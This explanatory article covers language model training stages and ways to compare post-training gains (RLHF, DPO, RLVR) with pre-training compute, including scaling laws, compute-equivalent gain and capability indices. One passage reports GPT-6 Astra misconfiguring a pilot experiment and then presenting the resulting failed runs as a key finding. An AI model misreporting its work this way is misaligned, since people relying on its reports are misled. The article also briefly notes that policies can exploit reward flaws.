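# What post-training adds to language models: RLHF, DPO, synthetic data and self-play compared with gains from pre-training

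## How a language model is trained, stage by stage

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train them in stages. The first and usually longest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

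Researchers disagree about how much of a modern model's ability comes from each stage of training. The answer affects where laboratories should spend their computing power and whether outsiders could track or limit AI progress by monitoring pre-training alone.

### Tokens and pre-training loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens beforehand. In pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The training algorithm then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the actual next token. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already includes that token.

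Pre-training loss measures how good the model's predictions have become. Researchers take a text the model has not trained on, find the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If the text reads "The ferry leaves at noon," for example, one of these is the probability the model gave to "leaves" after "The ferry."

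| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| leaves | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| noon | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The four values add up to 4.605, so the loss is about 1.15. Half of the total comes from "noon", the one token that was hard to guess. A model that put probability 1 on every correct token would have a loss of zero.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which here gives 3.16. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. "Pre-training loss" and "log-perplexity" mean the same thing, because taking the log of perplexity gives back the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats perplexity and loss as equivalent measures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

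Comparing two models' losses requires the same test text and, ideally, the same tokenizer. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer but harder predictions, so the average loss per token changes even if the model predicts the passage as a whole no better. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, proposes a measure that controls for this. Loss also measures only prediction. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

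### Compute and the Chinchilla law

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. To predict one token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

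where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this shortcut with an exact count for six model sizes and found it within about 10% each time.

Their main question was how to split a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

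L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Both penalties shrink slowly, as powers of N and D. Ten times the data cuts the third term by a little less than half.

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99 for Gopher. For Chinchilla it predicts 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 before rounding the terms. The unrounded losses differ by only about 0.06, but Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice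 exam covering many academic subjects. A small change in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do, and the formula does not predict which abilities will change.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains this by deriving that the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the compute budget when the two exponents are nearly equal. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The formula's fitted constants are approximate. Taken literally, they give 40 billion parameters as the best size for Gopher's compute budget, well below the 70 billion that Hoffmann's team chose after also using two other methods.

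"Best" here also refers only to the cost of training. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them far past the Chinchilla ratio. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 800 per parameter.

### The later stages

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example for the rest of the process because it released the data, code and intermediate models for every stage.

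After pre-training comes mid-training, in which the model still learns by predicting the next token, but from more selective data. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering. The model was then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to handle long documents. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes three changes that developers typically make at this point: better data, a falling learning rate (smaller adjustments to the parameters at each step) and longer input texts.

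The amount of mid-training data varies widely. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 30 trillion tokens of general text and then on 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training run of about 60 billion tokens, 40% of it on logic and reasoning, 30% on coding and software agents, and 30% on general chat. Some developers would count Qwen3's second phase as part of pre-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and in practice a published "base model" has usually been through mid-training already.

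Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with the answers it should give. It still learns to predict the next token, now in the example answers. People wrote many of the early examples. The examples for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 include synthetic (model-generated) ones, with long passages of step-by-step thinking before the answer.

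Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. This suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to demonstrate, such as tact or clarity. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score answers as people would, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Olmo 3 uses, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

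The last stage for Olmo 3, and for many recent models, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The data are problems with a way to check solutions. The model attempts each problem, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. RLVR provides much less feedback per token than pre-training, because an attempt of several thousand tokens may yield a single 1 or 0, while pre-training yields a correction for every token.

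Post-training uses a small fraction of the tokens in a language model's training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put it at 45 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, compared with about 6 trillion for all earlier stages. Post-training takes a larger share of calendar time. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days to reach a finished base model and then about 9 days of post-training, which is 16% of the total. The 9 days include running each stage several times with different settings, but not the extra reinforcement learning used for the later Olmo 3.1.

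### What reinforcement learning maximises

RLHF and RLVR share an objective, and four terms are enough to write it down. The policy, π, is the language model seen as a probability distribution over whole answers y to a prompt x. The reward, r(x, y), is the score of an answer, from a reward model in RLHF or a checking program in RLVR. The reference model, π_ref, is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage, typically the one that came out of SFT. The KL penalty is a charge for moving away from that copy. Training looks for the policy that maximises

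E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over those same answers. If the policy has made some answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, that answer carries a charge of β × ln 10, or 2.3β, each time it comes up. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, divide the reward by a constant instead of multiplying the penalty by β, which comes to the same thing.

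Without the penalty, a policy can drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward, or lose its fluency. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β lets it move further away to earn more reward. The penalty also makes the result depend on the reference model, because favouring an answer to which that model assigns almost no probability incurs a large penalty, however well the answer scores.

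### One try or many

The simplest score for a model on checkable problems is pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem on 2% of its tries, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%. The chance that 64 independent tries all fail is 0.98^64, or about 27%, so its pass@64 is about 73%.

Pass@1 matters to someone who asks once, but pass@64 can matter more for reinforcement learning, because a training run that samples 64 answers to this problem will usually include at least one success to reinforce. If the model never succeeds, a right-or-wrong reward gives it nothing to learn from. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only for producing one film quotation. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned the task after some 40 training steps without progress, while a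 smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it. Researchers use "coverage" to mean the probability a model already gives to good answers before reinforcement learning begins.

### How much does each stage contribute?

Companies often change the base model, the mid-training data, the example answers and the reinforcement learning all between one model and the next, so when the new model performs better, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to each.

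Informed people differ on how much weight to give pre-training. Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes from training a predictor on a great deal of data, and that the other methods are mostly ways of harnessing it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pre-training as supplying knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that a measure of pre-training alone misses at least half the picture.

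One obstacle is that the evidence comes in different units. Loss describes the base model, while benchmark scores usually describe the finished one. Putting the two on one scale requires a conversion, such as estimating how much extra pre-training compute would have produced the same gain. The stages also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and thinking traces into Olmo 3's mid-training data to prepare for post-training, and they judged candidate data mixes partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training. If such a model then does well after reinforcement learning, some of the credit belongs to the earlier choice of data, and the film-quotation experiment suggests that the same reinforcement learning on another base model could have achieved nothing.

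Many developers also release a finished model without its base model, and few disclose what they trained the base model on. OpenAI did publish losses for 13 of its models in November 2026, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses them. But OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so outsiders cannot run other models on the same text.

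Ivanov's estimate avoids some of these problems by using 19 reasoning models with public weights. Among models with equal base-model loss, later releases scored higher on an index that combines many benchmarks. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. That would mean about half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. That half may not all be due to post-training, since it includes the effects of anything else that improved over the same 18 months, such as longer reasoning at the time of use. Ivanov is also unsure that the figure holds for the leading closed models.

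## How a post-training gain is compared with a pre-training gain

Ivanov's comparison used loss for the base models and an index of test scores for the finished ones. People call both "capability", and also use the word for how useful a model is to someone doing work. A training method can improve one of the three without changing the others, so the size of its gain depends on which one researchers measure.

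### Prediction, problem-solving and usefulness

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they measure how many problems the model can solve. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. To measure usefulness, researchers ask people which of two answers they prefer, which gives a win rate, or have experts grade finished work.

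*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews two methods whose gains depend on the measure used. One of them, RETRO, lets a model look up similar passages in a text database as it writes. With the database, a model of 172 million parameters predicted web text better than one of 1.5 billion parameters without it. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the database made almost no difference.

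InstructGPT, OpenAI's early application of RLHF to GPT-3, mainly made the model more useful. Human judges strongly preferred its answers, and a version with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of truthfulness and summarisation. On many other standard tests, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3.

Loss is a poor guide to post-training gains. After RLHF, a model puts most of its probability on the kind of answer people like, so it can become worse at predicting ordinary web text while becoming a better assistant. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) concludes that perplexity was a good proxy for capability in early language models, but that post-training and reasoning have made it unfit for general evaluation. Perplexity still makes sense for comparing base models.

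Benchmarks can also mislead about how useful a model is. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results against the standard it expects of employees. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports results for six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's capability index.

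*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, the best two models each met 65% of the rubric items, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about those models. The AI systems did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, which may be why a model can lead an index and still produce work that isn't good enough.

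The size of a measured gain also depends on how graders award credit. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of freelance projects where evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. A training method that raised every project from 60% to 90% of the required quality would produce a large gain on Epoch's rubric without raising this index.

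### Compute-equivalent gain

Five extra points on a maths test are not the same amount of progress as five extra points in a win rate, so Davidson and colleagues proposed pre-training compute as a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a method is the factor by which pre-training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. To find it, researchers apply the method to a model trained with compute C and record its score, then estimate C′, the compute at which a model without the method would reach that score. The CEG is C′ / C.

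Suppose a model scores 50% on a test, and a model trained with ten times the compute scores 60%. A post-training method takes the original model to 55%. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the method has covered half of a tenfold step, and half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale is the square root of ten:

CEG = 10^(5/10) ≈ 3.2

A method that adds g points on a test where tenfold compute adds s points has a CEG of 10^(g/s). A 5-point gain therefore has a CEG of 10 if tenfold compute adds 5 points, but 100,000 if it adds only 1. A huge CEG can mean that the method is powerful or that extra compute hardly helps on that test.

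Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with a method beat a larger model without it. If the larger model took 20 times the compute, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is more than 20. Where they lacked such a pair, they drew a straight line through the few scores available. In one case, a checker for maths solutions that learned from human judgements of each reasoning step led to scores 8 points higher than one that learned only from final answers. Increasing pre-training compute about 200-fold had added 20 points, so the CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

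Besides training, their survey covers prompting and software that organises a model's work, neither of which changes the model's parameters.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of pre-training | Running cost, as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | none | 5 to 50 |
| A prompt to reason step by step | over 9 on several tests | none | 10 |
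| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked coding puzzles | over 22 on a coding test | 0.04% | 1 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
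| InstructGPT (SFT and RLHF) | over 3,900 on human preference; none on many language tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the methods in the survey have a CEG above 5 on the tests they suit. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gives a typical range of 5 to 30. The one-off cost is usually below 1% of the cost of pre-training. Davidson and colleagues point out that a government that monitors only large training runs would miss improvements this cheap.

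The InstructGPT figure needs the most care. Davidson and colleagues multiplied a gain of more than 30 from supervised fine-tuning by a gain of more than 130 from RLHF, which gives more than 3,900. The largest GPT-3 had only about 130 times the compute of the smallest model in the comparison, so the result couldn't be checked against a model with 3,900 times the compute. Post-training also aimed directly at the judges' preferences, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, whereas pre-training does not.

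Estimates of the CEG for Google's Minerva vary widely with the method used. Google made Minerva by further training its language model PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific papers, a step that many developers would now call mid-training. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, which puts the CEG above 67. Fitting a straight line to the scores instead gives an estimate of 1,700. The same method gives 1.2 million if Minerva also generates many answers to each question and the most common one is scored. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the scores don't follow a straight line.

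PaLM is also a poor baseline. Google trained all its sizes on 780 billion tokens, so the largest version had fewer than 1.5 training tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. With more text, the extra compute would have produced a bigger improvement, and the gains from methods measured against it would have looked smaller. When Davidson and colleagues estimated the value of step-by-step prompting from a different set of models, their estimates were much lower.

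They place little confidence in any single estimate, but they think that the estimates are informative taken together and that cheap methods can match one or two orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. This is plausible for tests that suit the method. It is weaker as a claim about general ability, because averaging the estimates cannot remove a bias that many of them share. Researchers tend to publish results on tests where their method does well, and to include a comparison with larger models when it makes the method look good. However, many of the figures are lower bounds, so the true gains may be larger.

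### Capability indices

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) applies to one benchmark, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as the best models approach the maximum score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch's count, so that researchers can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together, from one table of scores. The ECI treats each benchmark as a single item and predicts a model's score as

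score = σ( α × (C − D) )

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. With α = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit above it should score 73%, and a model one unit below it 27%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Models that took several benchmarks link the tests together: if the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder.

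The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and every α is halved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* therefore sets two reference points, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 at medium effort. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Since the zero point is arbitrary, a model with a score of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with 130.

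Whether equal distances mean equal progress depends on the choice of curve. The formula treats a move from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same size as a move from 95.3% to 98.2%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well but make the second step larger or smaller than the first. *Artificiality's First Exam* calls the choice of scale for a hidden factor of this kind arbitrary.

If researchers can find a larger model without the method that has the same index score as the smaller model with it, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the ratio of the larger model's compute to the smaller's, however Epoch numbers the scale. If they have to interpolate, moving the scale's two reference points still doesn't change the CEG, because g and s change by the same factor. The shape of the curve does then affect the CEG, and the effect can be larger the further they extrapolate.

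A single score also hides where a model is strong. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software benchmarks alone Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. How much post-training for one field can raise the overall index therefore depends on how many of the 41 benchmarks come from that field.

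### What a given base model can become

Researchers can look at all the models developers have built on base models of a given size, instead of estimating the value of one method at a time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. For each model, they recorded its score on a benchmark and the pre-training compute of its base model.

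Finished models built on the same base vary a lot, so an average would mix good post-training with bad. Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98th percentile instead, the score that only about 2% of models at a given level of compute exceed. They modelled this boundary as

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

where z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. The fitting procedure penalises a curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a score as for passing the same distance above it, which pushes the curve up until about 98% of the scores lie beneath it.

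At 10^24 FLOP, somewhat more than Chinchilla's compute, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH. It is 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To check whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, newer models kept scoring above the old curve.

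The gap between base models and the best post-trained models is small on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but large on IFEval and MATH. This is probably because post-training uses too little text to add many facts, but enough to teach habits such as following instructions exactly and working through a problem at length.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how high a model with 13 billion parameters could score at different dates. On MATH, this boundary rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept their lead. Post-training explains only part of the rise, because developers have also been training small models on more and more text, which increases compute even when the number of parameters is fixed, and have added mathematics to mid-training.

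The gap between a base model and the boundary is a vertical distance on a chart of scores against compute, while the CEG is a horizontal one. A gain of several points may equal only a small increase in compute where the curve is steep. Near the top, where the curve flattens, the same gain may equal more compute than anyone could buy, or the base-model curve may never reach the higher score. The S shape also supports Davidson and colleagues' doubts about their straight lines, which can fit the middle of the curve but not the parts near its ends.

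The boundary describes the thousands of models that people have released, and a new technique could move it. Many of those models were attempts to do well on these particular benchmarks, so the boundary's height partly reflects how much effort went into raising those scores. The boundary is a better guide to what a developer can achieve with a given base model than to how much any one stage of training contributes.

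### Where the comparisons go wrong

A base model's score depends heavily on the prompt, because the model may respond to a bare question with more questions. A few solved examples show it what to do. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and solved examples beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them, with no further training (the source of the figure of 26 in the table). Researchers who compared a fine-tuned model with a base model given only a bare question could therefore credit fine-tuning with a large gain that a better prompt would also have produced. In the InstructGPT comparison, a good prompt raised GPT-3's win rate by more than a 130-fold increase in size did. In a fair test, researchers give the base model the best prompt they can find and report what post-training adds beyond that.

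Prompting may account for some of the gap that Zhang and colleagues found on IFEval, which tests instruction following, a skill base models have had little training in. It would explain less of the gap on tasks that remain hard for base models even when the prompt includes good examples.

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a post-training method can change with model size. Suppose tenfold compute adds 10 points to a base model's score, from 40% at 10^23 FLOP to 50% at 10^24, and a post-training method adds 2 points to the smaller model and 5 to the larger. The method's CEG is 10^(2/10), or 1.6, at the smaller size and 10^(5/10), or 3.2, at the larger, so it would be wrong to quote either number as the method's CEG at every size.

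Davidson and colleagues note that one could equally define the gain as the compute a developer saves by using the method and keeping the score the same. In this example, scores with the method rise by 13 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so cutting compute by a factor of 10^(5/13), or about 2.4, would bring the score from 55% back to 50%. The two definitions agree only when the method adds the same number of points at every model size. Step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more, so measurements on small models can understate its value for the largest ones. For other methods, measurements on small models may overstate the value.

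A model can improve on a benchmark without seeing its questions by practising on many similar ones. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this from contamination, in which the test questions themselves leak into the training data. This practice is legitimate, and it directly serves a developer who wants a model that solves maths problems. But it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it.

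"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-related data before testing it. Doing so removed much of the advantage that newer base models had over older ones with the same compute. The same check can help separate the effects of pre-training and post-training. If a post-trained model beats its base by 15 points, and the lead shrinks to 3 after both are trained on the same practice questions, most of the gain came from familiarity with the task. Such practice can teach a real skill, but the gain is weak evidence of better general reasoning. When developers put practice questions into mid-training, the base model starts with a higher score, so post-training appears to add less.

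Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower kind of score inflation in leading models, caused by leaked test questions. They predicted scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from scores on an older test called MATH-500, and checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. Among 90 models, the newer ones did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.15). The check could not detect the effect of general practice in competition mathematics, which would raise both scores.

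A CEG counts pre-training compute but not the compute needed to run the model. In the best-of-100 method, a small model writes 100 solutions and a checker picks one, which beats a single solution from a model that took 26 times as much compute to train. But generating and checking 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute as writing one. If the compute per answer is proportional to the size of the model, the small model with its checker uses nearly eight times as much compute per question as the large model. With enough users, this extra compute would exceed the compute saved in training.

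Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raises the same issue, because the resulting models often write far longer answers than their base models, and some of their gain comes from that extra computation at run time. Capability indices do not correct for this. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the ECI takes each model's best score on a benchmark across all the settings tested, including different levels of thinking effort. If a model does best with 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the index uses that score and does not show how many tokens it took. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to compare the base and finished models with the same number of tokens per question, or plot both models' scores against the number of tokens.

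## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Christiano and colleagues introduced RLHF in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to train models to summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. The resulting model, InstructGPT, had the largest compute-equivalent gain in Davidson and colleagues' survey.

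### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

RLHF usually starts from a model that has been through SFT. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, and a person ranks them. Ouyang's labellers ranked 4 to 9 answers at a time. A ranking of 4 answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of 9 contains 36, so this collected comparisons quickly.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score, instead of probabilities for the next token. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

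P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeller's choice. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is σ(1), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller prefers A and 1.31 if the labeller prefers B. In the second case, training will push the two scores closer together or reverse their order.

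Adding the same number to every score would leave the reward model's loss unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores to make the labellers' own example answers average 0.

The reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by the labellers whose data they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would have.

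### Updating the policy

To train the policy on this reward minus the KL penalty, Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. Another network, the value model, estimates the score the policy could have expected. The actual score minus this estimate is the advantage, A, which is positive when an answer did better than expected.
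4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

PPO limits how far the policy can profitably move in one round. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two bounds. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an answer has an advantage of 2. Making the answer 1.2 times as probable raises the term from 2 to 2.4, but making it 1.5 times as probable also gives 2.4. There is nothing to gain from going past 1.2 until the policy has written new answers, so one lucky score cannot change the policy much. Clipping restrains each round of training, while the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the SFT model.

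PPO uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. This setup takes a lot of compute and memory and is hard to tune, which helped make DPO popular.

For a given reward model, the best possible policy multiplies the probability of each answer under the reference model by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.5, if one answer scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. In this sense, RLHF reweights answers that the SFT model could already have written. The change can still be large, because an answer that the SFT model would give once in a million tries can become common if its reward is high enough.

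### InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to 33,000. OpenAI used another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning, which needed no further labels. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Nearly half asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and over 96% of the data was in English.

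To test the result, labellers compared how the models answered prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The table gives the share of comparisons that the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won against other GPT-3 versions of the same size. The margins of error are 2 to 4 percentage points.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | 71% |
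| GPT-3 after SFT on the labellers' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

Labellers also preferred the version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Post-training used far less compute than pre-training. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. SFT took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together 1.8% of the pre-training compute. Davidson and colleagues put the share at 0.31%, and neither figure includes the labellers' pay.

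Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, money spent on RLHF helped more than money spent on a larger model. The win rates support this, but labellers were judging how well an answer served the request, so the rates don't show that the 1.3-billion-parameter model knew more or reasoned better than GPT-3, which was over a hundred times its size. GPT-3 often failed by doing something other than what was asked. When a prompt asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 replied in one sample with four multiple-choice options. On other tries, it answered the question about half the time.

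Some of the gains were in accuracy. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This improvement may come more from keeping to the text than from new knowledge.

People who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the labellers who had, so the improvement was not merely a fit to those labellers' tastes. The results were similar on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. But none of the judges had written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted.

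### Exam scores and calibration

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) tests ability more directly by comparing the base model and the RLHF model on the multiple-choice sections of a set of professional and academic exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. The prompts included worked examples, so the base model did not need RLHF to understand what to do. With that advantage removed, RLHF made almost no difference to the scores. The result covers only multiple-choice questions, so it is little evidence about long tasks, where a model has to plan and check its own work.

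RLHF damaged GPT-4's calibration. A model is well calibrated if answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. On part of MMLU, the average gap between probability and accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points in the base model to 7.4 after post-training.

One possible reason is that pre-training penalises a model for probabilities that don't match how often things occur, whereas RLHF favours whichever answer scores higher. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the first earns one point more in reward. With β = 0.5, the formula for the best policy gives the first answer a probability of 92%, although the evidence for it has not changed.

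### The alignment tax

In their first attempts, Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and choosing sensible endings for passages. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would tempt people to use models without RLHF.

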